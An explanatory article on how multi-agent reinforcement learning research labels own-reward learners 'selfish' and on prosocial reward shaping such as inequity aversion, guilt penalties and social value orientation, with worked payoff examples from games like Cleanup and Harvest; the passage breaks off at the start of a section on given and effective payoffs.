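# "Selfish" agents and prosocial reward shaping in multi-agent reinforcement learning

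## What is a "selfish" learner in a sequential social dilemma?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error from numerical rewards in a shared environment. Researchers use it to build programs that have to get along with other programs and with people, and to model how people come to cooperate or fail to. Much of this work compares learners that train only on the rewards the game gives them with learners whose reward also depends on how the rest of the group fares. Researchers usually call the first kind "selfish", "self-interested", "individualistic" or "egoistic", and the second kind "prosocial". These labels are informal, and researchers use "selfish" in particular to mean several different things.

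### Rewards, policies and independent learning

An agent, in reinforcement learning, is a program that acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives some description of the state of the environment, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or more often into a probability for each available action. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, state the aim in the standard way: find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, that sum is

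r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, and the weighted sum of rewards is the discounted return. With γ = 0.99, an apple worth 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return, and one that arrives after 500 steps adds less than 0.01. Discounting matters in the games described below because the benefit of overusing a resource is immediate, while the damage may come hundreds of steps later.

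Learning consists of adjusting the policy in the light of experience. In Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, the agent stores an estimate Q(s,a) of the return that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate a little towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

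Suppose the current estimate is 0, the learning rate α is 0.1, the discount factor is 0.99, the reward is 1 and the best estimate in the next state is 2. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98, and the estimate rises to 0.298. A deep Q-network does the same with a neural network in place of a table of estimates. Policy-gradient methods, such as the actor-critic algorithms and proximal policy optimization (PPO) common in later studies, raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. In all of these methods, the designer uses the reward r to specify what counts as doing well.

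With several agents the setting becomes a Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everybody's actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. Du and colleagues sort these games by their rewards. In a cooperative game all agents share one reward, in a competitive game the rewards sum to zero, and in a mixed-motive game each agent has its own reward, which sometimes rises with the others' and sometimes against them. The payoff to agent i is its own expected discounted return,

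Vᵢ = E[Σ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)]

where aₜ stands for the actions of all the agents at step t. The other agents' actions appear in this formula and their rewards do not.

The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is independent learning, in which each agent runs its own single-agent algorithm. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used it in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* to train pairs of deep Q-networks that "each regard the other as part of the environment". Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) call the same approach reactive training in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. Because the other agents keep learning, each learner's environment keeps changing, and a policy that used to work may stop working. Leibo and colleagues treat independent learning as a form of bounded rationality, because neither agent reasons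 about how the other one learns.

The extrinsic reward is what the game itself gives an agent, such as 1 for eating an apple. An intrinsic reward is a number the designer adds to it during the agent's training, and the training reward is the total that the algorithm is set to maximise. An own-reward learner is an agent whose training reward is only its own extrinsic reward. For an independent own-reward learner, other agents are in effect an unpredictable part of the environment. They affect which rewards it receives, but its update rule gives no weight, positive or negative, to their gains or losses.

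### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, or has reason to fear cooperating alone, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The standard example has two suspects in separate cells. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) give a version in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a blog post from DeepMind, the laboratory behind much of this research. In their version, each suspect serves one year if both keep silent and two years if both testify. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three. Testifying shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does, but if both testify, each serves a year more than if both had kept silent.

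Researchers usually write the game with rewards in place of sentences. In the matrix that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues use, the first number in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row and the second to the player who chooses the column:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional letters. R = 3 is the reward of mutual cooperation, P = 1 the punishment of mutual defection, T = 4 the temptation to defect against a cooperator, and S = 0 the "sucker" payoff of the lone cooperator. A matrix game counts as a social dilemma when the payoffs meet these conditions:

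| Condition | In words | Here |
|---|---|---|
| R > P | Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection | 3 > 1 |
| R > S | Mutual cooperation beats cooperating alone | 3 > 0 |
| 2R > T + S | Two cooperators together earn more than a defector and a cooperator | 6 > 4 |
| T > R ("greed") or P > S ("fear") | Defecting pays against a cooperator, or it pays against a defector | 4 > 3 and 1 > 0 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear, so each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Two related games each have only one of these properties. Chicken (R = 3, T = 4, S = 1, P = 0) has greed without fear, because a player gains by defecting against a cooperator but does better to cooperate against a defector. The Stag Hunt (R = 4, T = 3, S = 0, P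 = 1) has fear without greed, because the only reason to defect is that the other player might defect too.

Here, "greed" means the payoff difference T − R, and "fear" means P − S. A designer can compute both from the payoff table before creating any players.

### Cooperation as a property of policies

In a matrix game, a player cooperates by choosing a single action. Leibo and colleagues objected that cooperation outside the laboratory takes time, comes in degrees and has to be learned as a skill, often while watching what the other party has begun to do. They therefore proposed the sequential social dilemma, a Markov game in which "cooperate" and "defect" describe whole policies.

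The definition of a sequential social dilemma requires a Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. To get the sets, the researcher picks a measurable feature of behaviour and two thresholds. In the Gathering game, two players collect apples and can knock each other out for a while with a beam, and the feature is how often a policy fires the beam. Policies below the lower threshold cooperate, policies above the upper one defect, and policies in between belong to neither set. The researcher then has policies from the two sets play each other many times, averages the returns, and puts the averages in a two-by-two table. If the table satisfies the four conditions for a social dilemma, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

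A table of this kind becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a Schelling diagram instead. The diagram is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied choices between two options where each person's choice affects everyone else in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. His first example was ice-hockey players who would not start wearing helmets individually.

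The horizontal axis of the diagram shows how many of the other players cooperate, and the two curves show the remaining player's payoff from cooperating and from defecting. The Prisoner's Dilemma above has only one other player, so each curve has two points. The cooperator's curve runs from 0 (the other defects) to 3 (the other cooperates), and the defector's curve runs from 1 to 4. The defector's curve is always higher, so the remaining player always gains by defecting. This is a dilemma because the right-hand end of the cooperator's curve, where everyone cooperates, is higher than the left-hand end of the defector's, where nobody does. A higher defector's curve corresponds to fear at the left of the diagram and to greed at the right. In Chicken the curves cross. Cooperating gives the higher payoff when the other player defects (1 against 0), and defecting does when the other cooperates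 (4 against 3), so in the stable outcome one player cooperates and the other defects.

These curves can't be worked out by hand for a game with moving figures and growing apples, so Hughes and colleagues estimated them by training agents in assigned roles as cooperators or defectors. In one game they made defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean a river, and added a small group reward to encourage the rest to clean. In the other they made cooperators by barring some agents from picking apples where few were left. Agents in the river game counted as free-riders because they did not clean, whatever the reason.

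### Cleanup and Harvest

The games Cleanup and Harvest have become standard tests. Hughes and colleagues ran both with five players on a grid, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each player sees a 15-by-15 window of squares around itself and gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. A player can also fire a beam, which subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the reward of the player it hits.

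Cleanup is a public goods game, in which a player gives up some reward to provide something that benefits everyone. Apples grow in a field supplied by a separate body of water. Waste builds up in the water and slows the apples' growth, stopping it altogether beyond a certain level. Players have a second beam that removes waste, but it works only at short range, so whoever cleans has to leave the apples, and cleaning itself earns no reward. Each episode begins with the waste just past the level at which growth stops, so no apples grow until someone cleans. When enough others are cleaning, a player earns the most by staying in the field.

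Harvest is a commons game, in which players cooperate by holding back. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original version, in which players could remove each other from play for 25 steps. Later versions replaced removal with a fine. Apples regrow faster when other apples are near. In the version of Hughes and colleagues, an empty spot regrows its apple with probability 0.05 per step if there are three or more apples within two squares, 0.02 if there are two, 0.005 if there is one, and 0 if there are none. If a group strips a patch bare, nothing regrows there until the next episode.

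Perolat and colleagues explain the temptation to defect in terms of resource economics. Whoever takes a unit keeps all of the gain, while everybody shares the loss of future growth. Suppose each apple is worth 1, and eating the last apple in a patch prevents four later apples that five players would have shared equally. The eater gains 1 and loses 0.8, while the group as a whole loses 3. Hughes and colleagues call Cleanup and Harvest intertemporal dilemmas because defecting is the best policy over a short enough period, but its costs to the group build up later.

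*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses a five-player version of a third game, Escape Room. A door opens only if at least three agents pull a lever in the same step. Each agent that pulls the lever loses 1, and each agent standing at the open door gets 10. The group does best with three agents at the lever and two at the door, for a total of 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, but the agents at the lever get none of the door reward.

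### How the label spread

The abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced sequential social dilemmas describes its subjects as "self-interested independent learning agents". A few months later, Perolat and colleagues used "self-interested agents" in their abstract for the players of non-cooperative game theory, and in their introduction called their own learners "independent self-interested deep reinforcement learning agents". The title of Peysakhovich and Lerer's paper contrasts prosocial agents with "selfish ones", and the paper calls an agent "perfectly selfish" if it gives its partner's reward a weight of zero.

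DeepMind's post on the first of these papers uses the terms loosely. It opens with "self-interested people", turns in the next paragraph to how "selfish agents" come to cooperate, and by the fourth is discussing what "rational agents" would do. The subject shifts from people to programs to the idealised players of game theory, with no comment on the change.

Later papers also describe agents as "selfish". McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, call one set of agents "individualistic" in the text and "selfish" in a figure caption. (These agents were not quite own-reward learners, since their training reward included an added social term, set to favour the agent's own share.) Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, label their own-reward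 baseline "egoism" and refer to its "selfish agents". Mohamed and colleagues (2026) report that "selfish learners earn 0 reward" in Escape Room. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, train agents with a penalty for gambles that turn out badly for a partner, and list the run with the penalty set to zero as the "selfish baseline".

### Four uses of one word

In the last two examples, "selfish" describes which payoffs enter the training reward. Anyone with access to the training code can check this before the agent has taken a step, and the agent's later behavior doesn't change it.

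Other passages use the word to describe behaviour. Hughes and colleagues write of "individually selfish actions" that benefit the agent immediately and hurt the group later. McKee and colleagues say that each player can behave "prosocially (cooperation) or selfishly (defection)". Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, measure selfishness in this sense in Cleanup by dividing an agent's cleaning actions by the sum of its cleaning actions and the apples it has collected. An agent that cleans 30 times and collects 90 apples scores 0.25. At 0, they write, "the agent is self-interested and acts as a pure harvester". Yet most of the agents they study earn extra reward when their neighbours in a network collect apples. If such an agent only collected apples, it would count as "self-interested" on their index even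 though it trains on a reward that includes other agents' gains.

An agent trained only on its own reward can also act unselfishly. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of such "selfish" learners on Cleanup and classed a learner as a cleaner if it averaged at least 50 cleaning actions per episode. In all ten trials, one agent became a cleaner and did the public work, while the other became a free-rider. This is probably because, with only two players, neither gets any apples if both refuse to clean.

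"Selfish" can also describe the rational player of game theory, who chooses whatever gives the highest payoff. Hughes and colleagues built small two-player games in which an agent can press a button to send its own apples to the other player, to give the other player extra apples without losing any of its own, or to destroy the other player's apples. They write that "a selfish rational agent" would never press any of these buttons. They then tested an own-reward learner, and it behaved the same way. The test was worth running because game theory assumes that the rational player makes the best move, while a learner has to find that move and may fail. It can miss a profitable policy because it never tried it, or because the payoff came too late for the algorithm to connect it with the action.

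Sometimes "selfish" describes a motive, a state of the agent that represents a goal and guides its choices towards it. Hughes and colleagues introduce the economic model behind their work by describing agents who balance a "selfish desire for individual rewards" against a dislike of unequal outcomes. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* asks why people help each other if it is in their interest to care only about their own wellbeing. Within three pages, *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to conduct ("selfish defection"), payoffs ("selfish rewards") and psychology (a "selfish person", alongside "altruistic motivation").

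The training code shows which payoffs enter the reward, a record of play shows what the agent does, and an analysis of the game shows what a rational player would do. None of these by itself shows whether the trained network represents the agent's own gain as a goal in itself, so a claim about the agent's motive needs a different kind of evidence.

### What speaks for the convention

One reason to use the word "selfish" is that it is shorter than a description of the training reward, and readers need short names when a paper compares five kinds of agent. This is a modest advantage, since neutral names can be just as short. Mohamed and colleagues call the same baseline "plain PPO" in most of their paper with no loss of meaning.

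A stronger reason for using the term is continuity with game theory. The field borrowed the Prisoner's Dilemma along with its vocabulary, so an economist who reads that a learner is "self-interested" knows which payoffs it maximises. Wei and colleagues make the link explicit when they say that their egoist agents follow "the classical assumption of rationality". The term describes the learner's payoffs accurately, but its reasoning less accurately. The textbook player knows the game and considers what the other player will do, whereas an independent learner starts with random moves and treats the other player as part of the environment.

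The best argument for calling these learners selfish seems to come from research that uses them as models of people. Perolat and colleagues wanted to understand how communities manage fisheries, pastures and groundwater, so they designed their game to resemble experiments in which human participants earn money for the resources they collect. The DeepMind post describes trained agents as "an approximation to economics' rational agent model", also known as *homo economicus*. If a learner represents a self-interested person, then "self-interested" identifies the kind of person being modelled, much as a researcher might call one dot in a traffic simulation "the impatient driver". The word then applies to the program only as far as the program resembles that person.

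Leibo and colleagues note that social psychologists have proposed several traits that affect whether people cooperate, including trust, emotion, concern for future consequences and a stable preference about how others fare. Their learners, they write, "do not have internal variables that directly correspond to" these factors. They could instead vary the discount factor, the amount of stored experience and the size of the neural network, and each of these changed how often the agents defected. They add that the type of algorithm they used is a leading candidate for a theory of how animals form habits. Their model therefore covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit", as opposed to conscious deliberation. On that reading, a network that learns to knock out its rival and take the apples is more like a person acting out of habit than one who has weighed their own interest against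 somebody else's.

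## What does inequity aversion add to a learner's reward?

Inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, adds two penalties to a learner's training reward, one for earning less than the other agents and one for earning more. Hughes and colleagues took both penalties from an economic model of human behaviour and adapted them to games that run over many steps.

### Fehr and Schmidt's model

In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), the economists Fehr and Schmidt tried to explain why people seem fair-minded in some experiments and ruthless in others. In the public goods experiments they collected, 73% of 1,042 subjects contributed nothing in the final round. But in an experiment where subjects could pay to punish each other, about 80% contributed everything. Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people care only about their own payoff while others also dislike inequity,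 and that the rules of the game determine which group shapes the outcome.

They gave player i in a group of n the utility

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ/(n−1)] Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n−1)] Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where xᵢ is the player's own payoff and the sums run over all the other players j. The α term is the penalty for disadvantageous inequity (being behind), and the β term is the penalty for advantageous inequity (being ahead). Suppose three players earn 10, 6 and 2, and the middle one has α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. That player is 4 behind one player, which costs 0.5/2 × 4 = 1, and 4 ahead of the other, which costs 0.25/2 × 4 = 0.5. The utility is 6 − 1 − 0.5 = 4.5.

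Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least 0, less than 1, and no larger than α, so that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. A player with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it to someone poorer. At β = 1, players would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 will give up a dollar if that costs a richer opponent at least $1.25.

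They call this kind of inequity aversion "self-centered" because each player compares only their own payoff with the others' and ignores inequality among the rest. Under the two penalties, another person's gain raises a player's utility when the player is ahead of them and lowers it when the player is behind. The α term on its own therefore penalizes a player for other people's success.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with both penalties

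In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The penalties change nothing when both players make the same choice, because their payoffs are equal. When only one defects, the defector is 4 ahead and gets 4 − 4β, while the cooperator is 4 behind and gets 0 − 4α.

If the other player cooperates, cooperating gives a reward of 3 and defecting gives 4 − 4β, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium when both players have a β of at least 1/4. If the other player defects, defecting gives 1 and cooperating gives −4α, which is never more than 0. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium however large α is, and a larger α makes it worse to be the only cooperator.

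Estimates from human subjects suggest that the threshold is within the normal range. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* pools 289 estimates from 40 articles and arrives at a mean of 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β. With those values the game becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | −1.87, 2.68 |
| Defect | 2.68, −1.87 | 1, 1 |

This is a Stag Hunt, with fear but no greed. The estimates vary a lot between individuals, though, so an average above 1/4 doesn't mean that both players in a given pair exceed it. Fehr and Schmidt show that if only one does, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. But if the players move one after the other, a purely selfish first player will cooperate when it knows the second is averse enough to being ahead, because the second will then answer cooperation with cooperation.

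### From one move to a thousand steps

The model needs a single payoff for each player, but in Cleanup or Harvest the agents eat their apples at different moments. If the code compared rewards step by step, an agent would be "ahead" at the instant it ate an apple and level again one step later. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running sum of its extrinsic rewards that fades over time:

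eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t−1) + rⱼ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a number that sets how fast the sum fades. At each step the training reward is the agent's extrinsic reward minus the two penalties, now calculated from the running sums:

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − [αᵢ/(N−1)] Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − [βᵢ/(N−1)] Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

The formula in their paper has a subscript error in the last term, where agent j's sum appears twice and agent i's is missing. Their appendix also swaps the letters, using α for being ahead and β for being behind. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula correctly, as above.

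Demir and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.9, so each sum keeps 89.1% of its value from one step to the next. An apple counts for 1 when the agent eats it, for about 0.32 ten steps later and for about 0.01 after forty. The penalty recurs at every step while the apple still counts, so its total is much larger than β. If an agent stays ahead of everyone, one more apple adds a total penalty of β(1 + 0.891 + 0.891² + …), or about 9.2β. At β = 0.05, the value that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, the total is 0.46 if λ is 0.9, so the apple is still worth eating. If β is above about 0.11, the penalty exceeds the reward for the apple, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out by keeping β below 1.

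The method also requires information that the game does not provide, so Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe all the agents' running sums at every step.

### Cleaners and police

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with an actor-critic algorithm. Agents trained only on their own reward failed to reach good group outcomes in either game. Each of the two penalties helped in a different game.

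In Cleanup, when all five agents were penalized for being ahead, the groups settled into a pattern in which two agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the collective return was high. Hughes and colleagues explain that an agent with more apples than the others can reduce its penalty fastest by cleaning, because that grows apples for the others to eat. The penalty for being behind had no such effect, because fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive.

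In Harvest, the penalty for being ahead gave only a small improvement, even when all five agents had it. The penalty for being behind gave a much larger improvement, even when only one agent had it. That agent fined the others when they overharvested, and the apples lasted longer.

This penalty can give an agent a reason to fine another agent, even though it loses reward by doing so. Take α = 5, the value that worked best, and β = 0. Suppose the agent's running sum is 10, three others also have 10, and the fifth has 30. Being 20 behind the fifth lowers the agent's reward by 5/4 × 20 = 25. If it fines the fifth agent, it loses 1 and the target loses 50. It is then 1 behind each of the other three, which adds a penalty of 5/4 × 3 = 3.75, and being ahead of the target adds none because β = 0. Its training reward for the step is −4.75 instead of −25, ignoring the fading of the sums and any apples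 eaten.

Fehr and Schmidt had derived a similar result for people. In their public goods game, one player with a strong enough dislike of being behind can get a whole group of selfish players to contribute, as long as punishing others takes little from the punisher. In Harvest, the punisher loses only 1 point for every 50 it takes away.

Both solutions have drawbacks. Hughes and colleagues report that Harvest groups lost "huge amounts" of collective return to fines, even though they ate more apples. Cleanup required no fines, but most of the group had to have the penalty for being ahead, since agents without it could exploit those that had it.

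### Does the penalty change what pays or what gets learned?

A learner trained only on its own reward rarely discovers that overharvesting is bad for it in the long run, because the shortage comes so late. Hughes and colleagues suspected that inequity aversion helps by acting as an "early warning system". An agent that defects earns more than the others right away, so the penalty for inequity comes soon enough for the learning algorithm to connect it with the action.

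They tested this by delivering the intrinsic reward late. The benefit disappeared in Cleanup when they delayed the penalty for being ahead, and in Harvest when they delayed the penalty for being behind.

The benefit vanished when the penalties were delayed slightly, which suggests that their timing helps the agents learn. A delay makes it harder for the algorithm to work out which action caused a penalty. But the agent still collects nearly the same penalties over the episode, so a short delay should have mattered little if the penalties worked only by changing which policies have the highest return. The test does not fully isolate the effect of timing, because discounting also shrinks a late penalty. At γ = 0.99, a penalty delayed by 20 steps keeps 82% of its weight.

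In their appendix, Hughes and colleagues argue that the penalty for being ahead can make cooperation more rewarding than defection even in the short run. Suppose that defectors earn d, cooperators earn a smaller amount c, and a share p of a large group cooperates. The penalty lowers a defector's short-run payoff to d − βp(d − c), which is less than c only if βp is greater than 1. Since p is at most 1, β must also be greater than 1, a condition they do not state. In the sequential version, repeated penalties can add up to that much, depending on how slowly the sums fade.

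In the button games described earlier, the penalties also change which actions are rewarding. In Dictate apples, the agent with the button starts with all the apples, and pressing the button gives its own apples away. In Give apples, it starts with twice as many apples as the other agent, and pressing the button adds to the other agent's apples without reducing its own. In Take apples, it starts with half as many as the other agent, and pressing the button destroys the other agent's apples.

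Agents penalized for being ahead pressed the button significantly more often than own-reward learners in Give and Dictate. Agents penalized for being behind pressed it in Take. In Dictate, pressing can only reduce the agent's own extrinsic return, even in the long run, so better learning about distant consequences can't explain why these agents gave apples away. They did so because their training reward made giving worthwhile.

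### Later results

The effect of the penalties depends on their settings. In 2026, Mohamed and colleagues rebuilt the inequity-averse agent using PPO, a different learning algorithm. In Cleanup, a strong penalty for being ahead stopped the agents from eating at all. They attribute this to the backward-looking sums, which overstate the eater's lead. The sums count the apple an agent has just eaten but not the ones a cleaner will soon be able to eat. The running total of 9.2β worked out above probably contributes too, since a large β makes each apple a net loss for whoever is ahead.

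Their Harvest agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. The average collective return was −1,935, a loss equal to about 38 successful fines. All seven agents were penalized for being behind, so each had a reason to fire at whoever was ahead. Hughes and colleagues had found that one such agent could keep order, but a group of only such agents can evidently spend its time fining one another.

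Mohamed and colleagues also removed the need for agents to see each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then uses the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees happen to them. They added an estimate of each agent's prospects, so that an agent that cleans no longer looks worse off than it is. With five agents in Cleanup, each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The collective return was about 12% below that of the most productive group they tested, in which the poorest agent earned nothing. But when agents could see only part of the map, the estimate of prospects became misleading and cooperation collapsed.

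Wei and colleagues objected that running sums count only past rewards, which Hughes and colleagues also list as a limitation of their own method. Wei and colleagues replaced the two penalties with a formula that combines all the agents' future returns and gives more weight to the lowest. For two agents with returns of 9 and 1, the result falls from 5, the plain average, to nearly 1 as the designer favours equality more strongly. In Cleanup and Harvest, their agents earned more in total than inequity-averse agents, and the earnings were more evenly distributed.

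### Unequal agents

Comparing rewards makes sense as a test of who is cooperating only if agents that behave alike earn alike. Demir and colleagues studied games where they don't. They illustrate the problem with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one suspect has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. The payoffs are years in prison with a minus sign, and the first number in each cell belongs to the suspect with a clean record:

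| | Repeat offender keeps silent | Repeat offender testifies |
|---|---|---|
| Other suspect keeps silent | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| Other suspect testifies | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

The repeat offender is behind in every outcome, serving the longer sentence. Testifying always saves that suspect one year and narrows the gap between the sentences by three years, from 5 to 2 if the other suspect keeps silent and from 8 to 5 if the other testifies. The penalty for being behind therefore raises the repeat offender's gain from testifying from 1 to 1 + 3α. The suspect with the clean record is always ahead, and keeps silent once β exceeds 1/3. Inequity aversion can thus lead one suspect to cooperate and the other to exploit that cooperation.

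Demir and colleagues propose three changes. The most important is to measure each agent against its own range of outcomes. They rescale each agent's running sum so that its lowest value so far becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, then compare the rescaled sums. In the example, two silent suspects then count as equal, and a repeat offender who testifies against a silent partner counts as ahead and receives the β penalty. Second, they multiply the penalties by a weight for each type of agent, set by hand and usually higher for agents with more effect on the game. Third, agents no longer see everyone's sums. An agent updates its estimate of another's sum when that other agent is in view, and otherwise relies on estimates passed on by the agents it can see.

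They tested this in Coins, a game in which two agents earn points for any coin they pick up. When an agent takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses more points than the coin is worth. One agent earned 1.5 points per coin and the other 0.5. Agents trained only on their own reward picked up every coin they could and ended with an average return of about zero. Ordinary inequity aversion led to some cooperation, though less from the agent that earned more per coin. With the three changes, both agents learned to take only coins of their own colour.

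In Harvest, with five high-reward and five low-reward agents, ordinary inequity aversion penalized the low-reward agents so heavily that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. With the three changes, both types harvested, and they attacked each other less. The results are promising, but Demir and colleagues tested the changes together. The new weights multiplied the penalties by 4 or more, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from fairer comparison and how much from stronger penalties.

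### "Envy" and "guilt"

Hughes and colleagues write that the two penalties may "colloquially" be called "reductionist models" of envy and guilt. By the end of the paper, they have dropped this qualification and refer to "our guilty agents".

"Envy" describes part of what the penalty for being behind does. An agent in Take apples that destroys a richer agent's apples for no gain acts much as an envious person might. But the same penalty makes an agent police others in Harvest, where an observer might see justice or revenge instead. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), a later survey of the economics of fairness, treats "revenge versus inequity reduction" as a separate question. A fine aimed at whoever has the most apples would look the same whether the motive was revenge or reducing inequity.

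"Guilt" fits less well, because people usually feel guilty about something they did, while the penalty for being ahead depends only on the size of the gap. In Give apples, the better-off agent incurs the penalty even though the designers chose how to divide the apples.

Responsibility does seem to matter to people. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026) had participants choose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well. When the partner did badly in the lottery, participants reported being less happy if they had made the choice themselves than if the partner had. Of the several models of these ratings that the researchers compared, a "guilt-envy" model, with separate terms for being ahead and being behind, explained 35% of the variation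 in one study and 41% in another. A model that accounted for who had made the choice explained 37% and 43%. The difference is modest, but it suggests that inequity penalties leave out the effect of being responsible for the outcome.

### A guilt weight from human data

Mehta and Shah built a penalty that does depend on responsibility and based its size on human data. Two agents take turns choosing between a safe payoff and a lottery, which is drawn separately for each agent. If the chooser picks the lottery and the partner gets less than the lottery's average payoff, the chooser's training reward falls by w times the shortfall.

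To find w, they used records from 40 people who did the same kind of task in a brain scanner. The title of their paper calls the result "neurally grounded", but the calculation uses only the participants' happiness ratings and no brain signals. They estimated how much happiness fell after a bad outcome for the partner, and subtracted the fall when the partner had chosen from the fall when the participant had. The result was 1.118. They then trained agents with this weight and with three others:

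| Weight w | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.398 |
| 1.118 (from human data) | 0.459 |
| Human participants | 0.484 |

The fitted weight comes closest to the human figure, but this is weak evidence that it captures human guilt. The weight's standard error is 7.39, so the data are compatible with values from about −13 to 16. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate is not statistically significant and treat it as a starting assumption. They also trained each version only once. The units don't match either, since 1.118 is measured in points on a happiness scale and w multiplies a sum of money.

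The human choices may have had little to do with guilt. Gädeke and colleagues, who ran the experiment behind the data, found that participants in the scanner chose the lottery about as often when only their own money was at stake. Ordinary caution about risk could explain most of their safe choices. The researchers also note that they never asked participants which emotion they felt.

The agents may have learned only to be cautious. A lottery that pays h above or below its average leaves the partner short by h half the time, so the average penalty for choosing it is wh/2. With w = 1.118, an agent maximizes its reward by choosing the lottery only when the lottery's average payoff exceeds the safe payoff by at least 0.56h. An agent with the same penalty for its own bad draws would have the same cut-off. The trained network receives the safe payoff, the two lottery payoffs and whose turn it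 is, but no information about how the partner has fared.

The fit supports only the claim that one pair of agents, in one game, chose the safe option about as often as people did. It gives no reason to say that the agents feel guilt or take their partner into account when they choose.

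## What does social value orientation add, and does an angle of zero mean indifference to others?

Inequity aversion penalizes an agent for gaps between its own rewards and other agents' rewards. With social value orientation (SVO), the designer instead picks an angle that specifies how the agent trades its own reward against the average reward of the others. Researchers turn this angle into a training reward in two ways, both called SVO. An agent with an angle of zero learns only from its own reward under one formula, but under the other it loses reward when the others receive reward.

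### The ring of orientations

The angle comes from social psychology. In 1973 Donald Griesinger and James Livingston modelled a person's preferences as a direction on a plane, with the person's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical. The possible directions form a ring, on which 0° points towards gains for oneself, 45° towards equal gains for both, 90° towards gains for the other, and −45° towards gains for oneself and losses for the other.

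Psychologists usually divide the ring into named types. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) lists the standard cut-offs, which come from a 2011 paper by Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf. People above 57.15° are altruistic, those between 22.45° and 57.15° prosocial, those between −12.04° and 22.45° individualistic, and those below −12.04° competitive. If people trade payoffs at a constant rate, someone at 22.45° would give up 1 point if the other person gained at least 2.4, and someone at −12.04° would give up 1 point to make the other person lose at least 4.7. "Individualistic" therefore includes some people who would give up a little of their own payoff to cause a much larger gain or loss for someone else.

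Murphy and colleagues place a person on the ring using six choices between divisions of money, which are reprinted in *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). In one question, the options include 100 for oneself and 50 for the other person, and 87 for oneself and 81 for the other. Choosing the second over the first means giving up 13 so that the other person gains 31, which is worthwhile for anyone whose angle is above about 23°. Nine further questions separate prosocial people who want the largest total from those who want equal shares, and the two formulas for learning agents differ on the same point.

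### Given and effective payoffs

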